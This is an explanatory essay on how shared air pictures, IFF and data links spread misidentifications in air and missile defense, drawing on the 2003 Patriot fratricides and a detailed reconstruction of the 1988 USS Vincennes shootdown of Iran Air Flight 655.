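# Misidentification and friendly fire in networked air and missile defense, and what the cases predict for AI-fused targeting pictures

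## What a shared air picture is

Air defense units protect troops, ships and cities against aircraft and missiles, and they rarely depend on a single radar. A missile battery on land, a warship and a distant radar aircraft exchange reports over radio networks so that their crews see much the same map of what is flying, called the shared air picture. Objects on the map carry labels that identify what they are and whose they are. Crews decide whether to fire based on these labels, sometimes within seconds, and a wrong label can lead them to kill civilians or people on their own side. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18. The Patriot shootdowns were fratricide, or friendly fire, meaning a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

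Commanders share the picture partly to make such mistakes rarer. But when several crews see the same label on an object, they may be seeing one crew's judgment copied to every screen rather than several independent judgments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew mislabels one aircraft in twenty. Three crews judging independently from separate evidence would all get the same aircraft wrong about once in 8,000 times. But if one crew judges and the network copies its label to the other two, all three will be wrong once in twenty times, and their agreement adds no evidence that the label is right. Real forces fall somewhere between these extremes, depending on how they build the picture. The same problem can arise in the targeting pictures that militaries now assemble with the help of AI, where one model's output can reach a whole force.

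### From an echo to a label

A radar sends out pulses and times the echoes. One echo gives little more than a position at one moment. A computer joins the echoes from successive looks into a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position and motion. The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defense (2020) defines tracking as displaying or recording "the successive positions of a moving object". To do this, the software has to infer that the latest echo came from the same object as the one before it. The estimates of speed, heading and climb depend on that inference, and crews use them to guess at the intent behind the object's movements.

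When the inference fails, it produces a false track. The track may have no real object behind it, or it may show a real object with the wrong motion or type. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes an example from the 2003 war in Iraq, when electromagnetic interference produced a ballistic missile track on a Patriot display although there was no missile. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, puts two questions at the start of the Patriot crew's decision cycle: what is it, and whose is it?

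An object's classification is what it is, for example an aircraft, cruise missile or ballistic missile. Its identification is whose it is, for example friendly, hostile or unknown. The two overlap slightly in the Army's wording, because its definition of classification includes nationality. The distinction matters because a crew can get one right and the other wrong, with different consequences. A crew that correctly classifies a fighter as an aircraft still has to find out whose it is. One of several ways to do this is IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio question that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers.

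If the computer classifies the same fighter as a ballistic missile, the fighter will probably be taken for an enemy as well, because ballistic missiles have a distinctive flight path and the U.S. Army generally treats anything on such a path as hostile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, reported that in 2003 Patriot batteries fired at one friendly aircraft classified as an anti-radiation missile (a missile that homes on radars) and at another classified as a ballistic missile.

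### How many radars become one picture

A data link is a radio network that carries tracks and labels between computers. The two that matter most for the cases from 1988 onward are Link 11 and Link 16, which both connect ships, aircraft and ground units. On Link 11, a control station normally polls each unit in turn, and the unit transmits when polled. Link 16 is newer, resists jamming and needs no central station, because its users transmit in assigned time slots. On either link, each track has a number that everyone uses to refer to the same object. An officer can use the number to give an order about one symbol among hundreds without describing it. If the number is matched to the wrong object, the order or warning will be about the wrong object too.

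Correlation is the decision that two reports describe the same object and should be one track. When a ship and a land battery both detect an airliner, their radars will never put it in exactly the same place, so the system has to allow some gap between the two positions. If the allowed gap is too small, the airliner appears as two symbols, possibly with different labels. If it is too large, two aircraft flying close together appear as one symbol, and a label that was correct for the first is also applied to the second.

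Small errors in the equipment make this much harder. If operators set a radar's bearing wrong by one degree, the radar will place an aircraft 100 kilometers away about 1.7 kilometers from its true position. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (2016), the online copy of a manual from the 1990s, warns that without precise alignment between Patriot and the older Hawk missile system, "accurate air battle management will be impossible". A shared picture therefore depends on surveying and calibration that nobody looking at the screen can check.

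Several radars may track the same aircraft, so the network has to combine their data or choose among their tracks. Within a group of Patriot batteries, the command post processes data from all the Patriot radars that are tracking the object. For other sensors, as the U.S. Army describes it, reporting rules select the best sensor's track and send only that one across the network. Some newer systems instead compute a composite track from the raw measurements of several radars. Selecting one track saves radio capacity and keeps duplicates off the display, but it also hides any disagreement among the radars from the crews who receive it. A symbol on ten screens may represent four radars that agree or only one that reported, and crews cannot tell which from the symbol alone.

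### Who sits where

The battery is the smallest Patriot unit that can carry out a whole engagement, from detection to interception. Its crew controls it from the engagement control station, a truck-mounted shelter that holds the weapons control computer, the operators' consoles and the radios. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, an older manual chapter, describes the sequence. The battery's radar searches for and detects targets, the station receives the track data, and the crew and computer classify each target as unknown, friendly or hostile. Once they have classified a target as hostile, the computer can send a launch command to one of the battery's launchers by fiber-optic cable or radio.

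The batteries report to a battalion, which had four of them in the Army's standard organization as of 2020. The battalion fights from the Information and Coordination Central, another truck-mounted shelter, where an officer called the tactical director and an assistant work at two consoles. A panel between the consoles shows the status of every battery. The shelter also connects the batteries to everyone else, because a battery can use only Patriot's internal data link. Anything other services report over Link 11 or Link 16 reaches the battery through the battalion. Patriot sends its critical data by several routes in case one fails, but a battery that loses contact with the battalion keeps its own radar and loses the rest of the shared picture.

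Units share identification labels by voice as well as by data link. According to the U.S. Army, brigade and battalion generally keep three dedicated circuits open for the air battle: one for the automatic data link, one for the two tactical directors to discuss identification, and one for their assistants to discuss engagements. Operators can use the voice circuits to raise doubts that a data message cannot carry, if they have time and someone is listening.

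On a warship, the corresponding place is the combat information center, where operators watch tracks from their own ship and from other units, and the captain or a delegated officer directs the ship's weapons. An airborne warning aircraft, such as the American AWACS, carries a large radar above the terrain that blocks ground radars, and a crew of controllers who direct fighters and report tracks to others. Many of the American warships discussed here use Aegis, a combat system that connects the ship's radar to its missiles. The Army places its own fire control officers with the commanders who run the air battle, sometimes on an Aegis ship or an AWACS, and requires that they have access to the integrated air picture there.

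None of these crews necessarily has the right to fire. The joint force commander appoints an area air defense commander, usually the officer who also commands the air forces. That commander or a delegate holds engagement authority, the power to permit a shot. Identification authority, the power to assign an identity to an unknown contact, is granted separately. The U.S. Army notes that the highest headquarters able to manage engagements normally keeps identification authority, while the firing units help by forwarding target information. The headquarters then sends back an identity. Much of the time, then, commanders intend there to be one judgment rather than many, because a higher headquarters knows flight plans and safe corridors that a battery may not, and because it is dangerous in itself for two batteries to identify the same aircraft differently.

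How much the label matters depends on the standing orders. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, units may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly, including aircraft labeled "unknown", which "weapons tight" does not allow. Units keep the right to defend themselves under every status. If a battery loses data, voice and text contact with its headquarters, its commander takes over full responsibility for firing, within the rules and the last orders received.

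The Army is introducing a common command system, IBCS, to connect radars and launchers that used to depend on separate control stations. Pierce (2025), in *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*, reports a successful October 2025 flight test using the system.

### Semi-automatic and automatic engagement

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends an engagement, but the system fires only if a person authorizes it. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it. Hawley notes that in either mode the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

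The main argument for fighting ballistic missiles in automatic mode is that once the system has classified a target as one, the operator has very little time to decide anything. The U.S. Army told its crews in the 1990s to use automatic mode for this reason. Hawley accepts the argument for large salvos, which would overwhelm operators approving each shot, but he objects to the origin of the automatic logic. A contractor's engineer told him that the designers had adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s American antimissile system built to meet a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, amid friendly and civilian air traffic, where it is much more likely to misclassify or misidentify a target.

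Hawley also complains that automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can steer the process. One such point is an order called "engage hold," which prevents automatic engagement of a chosen track while the system stays in automatic mode. But to use it, someone needs a reason to doubt the track's label, and has to pick out the track and give the order in time.

In automatic mode, a wrong label can cause the system to fire a missile without human approval, while in semi-automatic mode an operator still decides whether to act on the label. In practice, the difference depends on the crew. Hawley, after decades with the system, thinks a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whichever mode is selected. If he is right, an operator provides a second judgment only when they know enough to disagree with the label.

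### Three ways a force can go wrong

A wrong label can spread through a shared air picture. One station makes the mistake, the data link carries it, and other crews either act on it or repeat it back as confirmation. Selecting one "best" track and concentrating identification authority both make this possible. Agreement between stations does not prove that an error spread this way, because two radars that suffer the same interference can each produce the same false track independently. This is a common-cause error, a mistake that several observers make because they depend on the same faulty source. It looks the same on the screens as an error that spread, but cutting the link between the stations would not have prevented it.

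A unit can also err alone because it is cut off from information that might have corrected it. This was a large part of the Defense Science Board's diagnosis after the 2003 Iraq war. The board found that the links and correlation air defense systems need to exchange data, match their tracks and absorb each other's information were "simply not there", although it wrote that people assume such sharing is routine. It concluded that a Patriot battery on the battlefield "can be very much alone". The battery's closest connection was to its battalion, and even that was sometimes weak. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts* describes Army leaders who still have this complaint and want to stop deploying a Patriot battery that "operates in a vacuum", though they have wider strategy in mind as well as data.

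The remaining possibility is that someone in the force has a correct view and nobody uses it. Another ship may identify the aircraft correctly but not report it, or report it too late, or the crew with the weapons may hear the report and carry on anyway. The most likely example is from 1988, when the captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was near the Vincennes, concluded that the approaching aircraft was not a threat.

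Not all of the cases from 1988 to 2026 involve a wrong label spreading from one station to others, and some show more than one of these failures at once. The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure can make another worse. A battery that erred in isolation needed more connection, but in a force where one station's mistake was already on every screen, more connection would not have helped and could have carried the mistake further. Where somebody had the right answer and it went unused, the link may have been fine, but the force lacked a way for one dissenting crew to stop another from firing. Sorting a case properly requires knowing who attached the label first, what each of the other stations had from its own sensors, and what passed between them before the launch. Investigators have not always been able to find this out. The Defense Science Board conceded that there was often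 too little data to pin down the exact causes of the 2003 incidents.

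## How aircraft are identified and how an identity label travels

Air defense crews can rarely see the aircraft they are identifying. They infer whose it is from a coded radio reply, details of its radar echo or its own transmissions, the way it flies, and whether it is where friendly aircraft have orders to fly. These methods fail for different reasons, and most are much better at confirming that an aircraft is friendly than at proving it is hostile.

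### IFF and what silence means

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is nearly as old as radar. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a report to the U.S. Congress on friendly fire, describes the early attempts in the chapter *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*. In 1937 the British ran a wire with a switch in it along the fuselage of a few test aircraft. Opening and closing the switch in a regular pattern made the radar echo grow and shrink. This worked for single aircraft, but in a group one aircraft's switch could open just as another's closed, jumbling the pattern.

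Engineers then turned to the transponder, a radio that answers a radar pulse with its own pulse. The first transponders replied on the radar's frequency. By 1941 radars used too many frequencies for this to work, so IFF got a separate channel. In 1942 the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory began designing a system that sent queries at 1,030 megahertz and replies at 1,090. Civil and military transponders still use both frequencies.

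Modern transponders reply to several types of radio query, called modes. Civil air traffic control uses Mode 3. The controller gives the pilot a four-digit code, the pilot enters it, and the transponder sends it in reply to any Mode 3 query. An air defense crew can match the code to a flight plan, but a pilot can enter it wrong, and an enemy can copy it because it is not secret. In Mode 4, the crew's equipment sends an encrypted query, and only a transponder with the current key can work out the right reply. Mode 5 uses stronger encryption and ties the exchange to the time of day so that an enemy cannot record a reply and replay it. It can also send the aircraft's individual number and position.

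Mode 5 was still in development in February 2004, when a specialist from the Naval Air Warfare Center briefed the Defense Science Board on it. The United States and its NATO allies later planned to finish replacing Mode 4 around 2020. Governments publish little about how many aircraft, ships and batteries now have working Mode 5 equipment. Installed equipment can also fail, and IFF faults aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg preceded a friendly-fire loss in December 2024.

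A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply proves very little. The aircraft may be an enemy, but it may also be an airliner, which has no military keys, or a friendly fighter with a failed transponder, an expired key, or a wing blocking its antenna in a turn. The fault may also be in the equipment that sends the query, in which case every friendly aircraft in the area will appear not to reply. *Combat Identification Systems* (1995), a report by the congressional audit office GAO, found the same basic limit in newer Army and Navy systems, which could identify only friends with compatible equipment.

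The meaning of a missing IFF reply depends on how many of the aircraft in the area are hostile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 aircraft pass through a battery's area, 990 of them friendly and 10 hostile, and that IFF fails on 2 percent of the friendly ones. About 20 friendly aircraft and all 10 hostile ones will be silent, so a silent aircraft is twice as likely to be friendly as hostile. If half of the thousand were hostile, the same failure rate would leave 510 aircraft silent, 500 of them hostile. The Office of Technology Assessment likewise concluded that in wars where the United States dominates the air, any unidentified aircraft is likely to be friendly, so a missing reply would probably not justify firing. The United States dominated the air in Iraq in 2003, and Mode 4 performed very poorly in that war.

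### Echoes, emissions and flight path

Some methods need no cooperation from the aircraft and can, in principle, identify both enemies and friends. The simplest is to listen for the aircraft's radar and radio transmissions, which have characteristic frequencies. Radar pulses also have characteristic shapes and timing. A pilot can defeat this method by keeping the radar off, although the Office of Technology Assessment mentions that it might be possible to provoke a transmission, for example by appearing to threaten the aircraft. This method also fails when both sides fly the same equipment, as coalition and Iraqi forces did in 1991.

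Radar can also help identify a jet by its engines. Radar waves enter the air intake and bounce off the spinning blades, whose motion slightly shifts the frequency of the echo. The pattern differs from one engine type to another, and it should at least separate fighters from transports, because their fans are so different. But it identifies the engine rather than the aircraft. The Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport use the same engine, while F-16s don't all have the same one. The radar also has to be at the right angle to the target, which it may not be for long in combat.

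High-resolution radar, still in development in 1993, is meant to show the shape of an aircraft. An ordinary radar pulse lasts about a microsecond and is about 300 meters long, so an aircraft appears as a blob. A pulse of a few nanoseconds is only a meter or two long and can separate the echoes from different parts of the airframe. A computer compares the result with a catalog, which has to cover every potentially hostile aircraft from every angle. Some aircraft look alike from certain directions. A trade journal wrote, for example, that the Soviet Su-27 resembled the U.S. Navy's F-14 from ahead or behind. The software also checks for a few defining features, and an enemy who learned which ones could disguise them. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the United States could not share the method with all its allies, so units defending the same airspace may be unable to apply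 the same test.

Crews can assess the flight path of any tracked aircraft without special equipment, using its speed, altitude, heading and place of origin. If an AWACS crew has followed an aircraft since it took off from an enemy airfield, few would dispute that it is an enemy. But the identification lasts only as long as the track does. The radar may lose the aircraft when it flies behind a mountain or close to a friendly aircraft, and when a distinct echo reappears, nobody can tell from the radar whether it is the same aircraft.

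Friendly forces also sometimes behave in unexpected ways. The Office of Technology Assessment's chapter *Avoiding Fratricide* describes how, in the 1991 ground war, American troops mistook lost American armored personnel carriers for Iraqi ones because the carriers were cutting across the direction of advance. A damaged fighter diving for the nearest runway can likewise look hostile.

### Corridors, flight plans and speed rules

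Commanders can also make identification easier by controlling where friendly aircraft fly. They publish flight plans, set altitudes and speeds for returning aircraft, and keep friendly aircraft out of missile engagement zones, which are strips of airspace that missiles defend. Defenders can then treat anything that enters a zone as hostile. Friendly aircraft cross these zones through corridors, which commanders have to move often because an enemy can find them by watching the aircraft that use them.

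These rules identify an aircraft as friendly only if its pilot and the missile crew have the same current instructions. In the 1991 Gulf War, Navy and Air Force radios were not always compatible, and the daily orders listing flights were so long that they took a long time to send. A pilot who is lost, damaged or short of fuel may also break the rules for good reasons.

Patriot made it harder to keep missiles and fighters apart, because in Europe its range would have covered nearly all the airspace that fighters needed. Restricting the range would have wasted much of an expensive weapon's capability, so the services began testing zones where both could operate. In the Gulf War, commanders kept Patriot on permanent hold against aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that no ground-to-air fratricide occurred, despite numerous violations of Army air defense areas, but that Patriot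 also contributed essentially nothing to defense against aircraft. That was acceptable against Iraq's air force in 1991 but might not be against a stronger one. After the 2003 war, the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors in addition to repairing Mode 4.

### From evidence to a label

None of these methods settles identity in every case, so crews and computers combine them under a set of rules. Those rules must also cover ambiguous targets, which, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, can be treated as friendly until proven hostile or as hostile until proven friendly. The first rule lets more enemies through, and the second kills more friends and civilians. Commanders choose based on what they are defending and how much harm each mistake would do.

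Real rule sets are mostly secret, but a simple invented one shows how they can go wrong. In this one, the computer labels a track friendly as soon as it receives a valid encrypted reply, whatever else is known about the track. Otherwise, it adds a point for each suspicious fact: the aircraft sends no encrypted reply, sends no civil code, is outside the corridors, is flying fast, or is heading for a defended site. Three points make the track "suspect".

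A friendly fighter whose transponder has failed scores two points for that single fault, because the transponder would have answered both questions. If the fault is electrical and has also damaged the navigation equipment, the fighter may drift out of its corridor and score a third point. The computer has then counted one fault as three pieces of evidence. Adding more indicators to the rules would not help much if the same fault affects them too.

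Rule designers can reduce the problem by ranking the sources, so that, for example, a pilot's visual identification outranks a guess based on speed. Operators can usually also override the computer's label by hand, which is valuable when they have learned something the computer does not have, perhaps over the radio. But an override can stay in place after the reason for it no longer applies, especially after a change of shift, and then it prevents the computer from correcting the label when newer evidence arrives.

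### Following one label over Link 16

Link 16 gives friendly forces another means of identification, because each unit on the network regularly transmits its encrypted position and identity. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), a manual for all four U.S. services that uses an older name for Link 16, calls this one of the link's most important benefits and says it should reduce fratricide. These transmissions help identify only aircraft that have a Link 16 terminal, and in 2000 only 25 of the Air Force's F-15s had one.

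Everything else appears on the network only if somebody reports it. Suppose an American cruiser detects an aircraft and gets no IFF reply, and the crew labels the track "suspect", a Link 16 term for a probable enemy. The ship's computer gives the track a number from a block reserved for the ship, then transmits a report of the aircraft's position, motion and label in one of the ship's time slots.

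A full label can include the environment, identity, kind of platform, current activity, specific type and nationality. The Air Land Sea Application Center manual gives the example of a friendly air track labeled as a Canadian F/A-18 fighter on combat air patrol. None of these entries records why the track was given its identity. The link can also carry some IFF information, so a receiving crew may get part of the evidence. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Data Network Operations* (2014), the manual for the officers who run these networks, states that the links exchange processed track reports. The radar echoes and any doubts the cruiser's crew had stay on the ship unless someone mentions them by voice.

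A Patriot battalion ashore receives the report, and its computer compares the track with those from its own radars. If one matches, the battalion's crew sees a suspect aircraft that Patriot is also tracking. The judgment that the aircraft is suspect comes only from the cruiser, but the crew could easily count two sources for it because the Patriot radar has confirmed that an aircraft is there.

The unit with the highest track quality is responsible for reporting a track. Track quality is a number from 0 to 7 on Link 11 and from 0 to 15 on Link 16. Each Link 16 value corresponds to a range of positional accuracy, and the top value requires accuracy better than 50 feet, or about 15 meters. Track quality measures how accurately a unit has located an aircraft, which may be unrelated to how reliably the unit has identified it.

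If the aircraft flies toward the coast and the battalion's track becomes better than the cruiser's, the battalion takes over reporting and may keep sending the "suspect" label it received. A crew that joins the network then will see a Patriot unit reporting a suspect aircraft, although nobody in that unit has judged it suspect. To trace the label back to the missing IFF reply, an investigator would need the earlier messages, and the crew would need to ask.

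Labels can also lose detail when they pass from one link to another. The Federation of American Scientists' *Electronics Material Officer*, a Navy training text, lists the identities on Link 11 as friendly, hostile and unknown. Link 16 added "neutral", so a neutral airliner has to be given a different label when a ship forwards its track to Link 11. The Air Land Sea Application Center notes that ships still using older combat software in 2000 lost the extra content and precision of Link 16 messages when they received them, and that their operators could not tell which link a report had come from.

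Forwarding between Link 11 and Link 16 can fail altogether. The forwarding ship assumes that any unit broadcasting its own position on Link 16 also reports its tracks there. If a unit uses Link 16 only to control aircraft and reports its tracks on Link 11, the ship will not forward them. Crews on Link 16 will not receive those tracks and may have no reason to suspect that any are missing.

### When two units disagree

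If an AWACS crew has followed the same aircraft from a friendly base and labeled it a friend, the network now has two conflicting identities for it. Link 16 has messages for reporting differences in IFF data and for managing tracks, but according to the public manuals, people do much of the work of resolving a conflict. The Joint Chiefs of Staff assign this work to a joint track data coordinator, who identifies conflicts, tells the units concerned and helps them find the cause, such as incompatible systems, different versions of the same message rules, or an operator's mistake. Whoever holds identification authority can then decide on the label. This takes time, which a crew that believes it is under attack may not have.

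It also depends on somebody noticing the conflict. *Navy Interoperability*, an article by CNA, a research organization that works for the U.S. Navy, describes a hypothetical case in which a destroyer, an AWACS and a fighter track the same jet. Each system shows a different position, course or identity, and one display shows two aircraft. None of the officers knows that the displays disagree. CNA calls this situation "incredibly common". Its analysts sail with the fleet, record what each crew's display shows during an exercise, and compare the recordings with GPS data from the aircraft. They have found that systems can receive messages in the same standard format and still process them differently.

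CNA is describing its own work and has an interest in the problem looking serious. Still, comparing recordings with GPS is a fairly direct way to find errors, and it shows that a data link does not guarantee a shared picture. CNA's research in the 1990s helped produce a common correlation algorithm that nearly all U.S. and allied systems now use. About a decade later, different interpretations of that standard and the growing number of links were causing new discrepancies.

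### The standard track errors

Engineers measure these errors by comparing the display with what was flying. Stone Soup's *Source code for stonesoup.metricgenerator.tracktotruthmetrics*, part of an open-source library for testing tracking software, defines several of the usual measures. Suppose ten aircraft are flying and the display has tracks on nine of them. Two of the nine have two tracks each, and one other track matches no aircraft. Completeness, the share of real objects with a track, is 0.9. Ambiguity, the number of tracks per tracked object, is 11 divided by 9, or about 1.2, when it should be 1. One track in twelve is spurious. Stone Soup measures identity separately, because a display can have one track on every aircraft and still have the wrong labels. The examples below use invented figures.

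One aircraft can appear as two tracks. For example, a cruiser and a battery might place the same airliner 1.5 kilometers apart when the software merges tracks only if they are within 1 kilometer of each other, so it keeps both. The cruiser has matched its track to a flight plan and labeled it neutral, but the battery's track is still unknown. Other crews now see an unknown aircraft flying beside an airliner, as an attacker might do to hide. Patriot was a particular source of extra tracks in 2000, according to the Air Land Sea Application Center, because it tracked every radar return in its search area and its crew could not correlate tracks by hand. Patriot crews could overload other units' systems without knowing it.

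A radar beam one degree wide is about 1.4 kilometers across at a range of 80 kilometers, so two aircraft flying side by side, 500 meters apart, may return a single echo and appear as one track. If one is friendly and answers IFF, the track gets a friendly label, which also protects the enemy aircraft beside it. If the crew has already labeled the track hostile, the friendly aircraft is in danger.

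Tracking software can swap two aircraft's identity labels when they pass close together. Suppose a friendly and a hostile aircraft are both flying roughly east at 250 meters per second, with the friend 2 kilometers to the south. Each is heading 10 degrees toward the other's path, so they meet after about 23 seconds and the radar briefly cannot separate them. If they fly straight on, the friend comes out to the north. If each turns away by 20 degrees, the friend comes out to the south. The radar echoes afterward are in the same places either way. If the aircraft turned, software that predicts straight flight will swap their labels, and both tracks will still look smooth.

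**A track number can be reused or swapped.** For example, two ships report the same airliner as tracks 2101 and 3340. The software correctly merges the tracks and keeps 3340, and some minutes later a ship gives the free number 2101 to a helicopter. An officer who wrote down the old number asks for the altitude of 2101 and is correctly told "500 feet", but now believes that the airliner is flying at that height. Link 11 makes reuse more likely because its track numbers use only the digits 0 to 7, and the range that the Air Land Sea Application Center gives for tracks, 0200 to 7777, contains only 3,968 numbers. Patriot needs a block of 512. A changed track number contributed to the confusion aboard the Vincennes in 1988.

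**Misaligned sensors.** Suppose a friendly aircraft flies down the center of a safe corridor 3 kilometers wide that runs straight toward a radar whose bearing is off by one degree. When the aircraft is 100 kilometers away, the display will show it about 200 meters outside the corridor, and a rule set that relies on corridors will treat this as evidence that it isn't friendly. The track quality number may not reflect the error. On Link 11, according to the Air Land Sea Application Center, that number depends on the sensor's accuracy, the time since its last update, the track's speed, and how well the unit knows its own position. It doesn't account for a wrong bearing setting, so the misaligned radar can still have the highest quality number and become the one that reports the aircraft to everyone else.

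## The shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655, July 1988

The cruiser USS Vincennes had an accurate radar track on Iran Air Flight 655 almost as soon as it took off from Bandar Abbas, in southern Iran, on July 3, 1988. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded it climbing steadily and sending a civil transponder code. Seven minutes after takeoff, Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles at the airliner because his crew had told him it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward the ship. All 290 people on board died.

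Most of the detailed evidence comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team used the ship's data tapes, which gave the airliner's position, altitude and transponder replies second by second and showed which buttons most operators had pressed. The team did not have the airliner's flight recorders, and the tapes could not show what Rogers and his two closest advisers had called up on their own consoles. Fogarty was also investigating his own command, since he came from U.S. Central Command, which oversaw the ships. The tape data are still the most reliable part of his report, because evidence from the frigate USS Sides and intelligence sources supports them.

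### Seven minutes

Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, where the U.S. Navy escorted tankers. An Iraqi aircraft had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, and under the Navy's revised rules, captains did not have to wait to be shot at. In late June 1988 Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and American intelligence warned of an attack around the July 4 holiday. A standing order already labeled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

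On the morning of July 3 the Vincennes was also fighting Iranian small boats. The boats had fired on its helicopter at about 06:15 (all times here are UTC), and the cruiser and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on them at 06:43, four minutes before the airliner took off. At 06:50 a round jammed in one of the cruiser's two main guns. The ship turned hard at 30 knots so that the other gun could fire on the boats, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information center.

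The table follows the airliner as the tapes recorded it. Ranges are in nautical miles, each about 1.85 kilometers.

| Time | Range | Altitude (feet) | Aboard the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the airliner; an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | Its track number changes |
| 06:49 | 40 | about 4,000 | First radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military IFF code and a "possible F-14" |
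| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells its commander it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 | Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | The last civil-frequency warning goes out, from USS Sides |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 | about 12,400 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

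Several facts about the flight made it look suspicious. It was 27 minutes late, so it did not match the airline schedule that the identification supervisor checked when the track appeared. It was 3 to 4 miles off the center of its 20-mile-wide air corridor, and Rogers had seen airliners keep to the center line. It was also lower than the airliners he was used to, because its assigned altitude was only 14,000 feet.

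The airliner did not answer any of the ships' radio warnings. Five went out on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one, three of those from the Vincennes and one from the Sides. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably not listening to the civil distress channel, because they were busy with the climb and had to talk to two air traffic control centers. Even if they were listening, the warnings contained little that would have told them which aircraft was being addressed. The three civil warnings from the Vincennes addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft by its course and speed. Only the last, from the Sides, mentioned a transponder code.

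### How "F-14" became a fact

The most important evidence that the aircraft was a fighter was a single IFF reply. The identification supervisor saw code 1100, which intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, in Mode 2, a military mode that the airliner's transponder did not have. The Aegis computer never recorded a Mode 2 reply from the airliner, only the civil code 6760 that the control tower had assigned.

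Fogarty attributed the supervisor's reading to another aircraft's reply. The supervisor's IFF readout accepted replies from a set distance, which did not follow the selected track unless he moved it by hand. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the readout stayed on the airfield while the airliner flew toward the ship. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far over the water, and a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered, but nobody identified one that did. The explanation fits the tapes, although several other operators also recalled seeing a Mode 2 reply.

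Some of the crew were already expecting a fighter. They remembered hearing a report of F-14s on an internal voice circuit and believed it came from the ship's signals intelligence room. The operator there denied making it. Fogarty concluded that the report probably did come from that room, but added that the effect was the same if the crew only believed it had.

At about 06:50 the identification supervisor announced a "possible F-14" to all stations on the internal circuit. The tactical information coordinator, whose job included telling other ships about air tracks, sent the aircraft another IFF query and got only a civil reply, but he still reported it to the other ships by voice as "Astro", the code word for an F-14. Another operator typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen. Rogers's chief air defense adviser told the task force commander in Bahrain that an Iranian F-14 was inbound.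 Within about a minute the crew had dropped the word "possible", although no new evidence had come in.

The commander's approval added no evidence either. Link 11 was not working on his flagship, so he had no way to check the track himself. He agreed that the Vincennes could fire if it warned the aircraft first, partly because the ship's crew had identified it as an F-14. The crew of the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal also heard the F-14 label by voice and answered that they held the track. But the carrier's radar aircraft had the track only from Link 11, not from its own sensors, so the Forrestal's reply may have shown only that the link was working.

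One officer in the combat information center saw the aircraft rising slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet, jumped up and told Rogers and his air defense adviser that it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Crew on the nearby Sides also thought it was an airliner. The officer's warning had little effect. In the next minute, the Vincennes sent warnings to an "Iranian F-14" on the military frequency and still addressed an "unknown aircraft" on the civil one.

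The misidentification persisted after the shootdown. The Vincennes reported by voice at 07:19 that it had shot down an F-14, and a written message from the task force confirmed the kill minutes later. The first public account from Washington, given by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated what the crew had believed about the flight. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares that account with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had wrongly said that the aircraft was diving, flying faster than 500 miles per hour and outside its normal corridor.

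### The missing descent

The tapes show the airliner climbing until the missiles hit it. According to the US Department of Defense, the altitudes Rogers heard were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at roughly 06:53:45. After that, the tactical information coordinator reported that it was descending. He said he used every gap on the circuit to keep the command team from forgetting the aircraft during the gunfight, and he was reportedly yelling by the end. Rogers's adviser passed the reports on. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that a quick look at the readout in front of the adviser would have shown the altitude increasing.

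Other operators also remembered the aircraft as lower than the tapes show. An air controller recalled 7,700 feet at 15 miles, where the computer recorded 11,000. The identification supervisor remembered it at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots, shortly before launch, when the computer showed it climbing through 12,000 feet at 380 knots. The 7,800-foot figure came up repeatedly in testimony. Fogarty traced one instance to the falling wreckage, which passed that altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck.

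This explains how the crew could have remembered a real reading in the wrong place, but it cannot explain false reports made before launch. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had either confused range with altitude on his readout or called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes. Fogarty's list of the circuits the ship recorded does not include the internal ones that carried these reports, so the exact words and times depend on what people remembered. Three other operators supported the coordinator, but Crowe, reviewing Fogarty's report, doubted that they had reached their conclusion independently.

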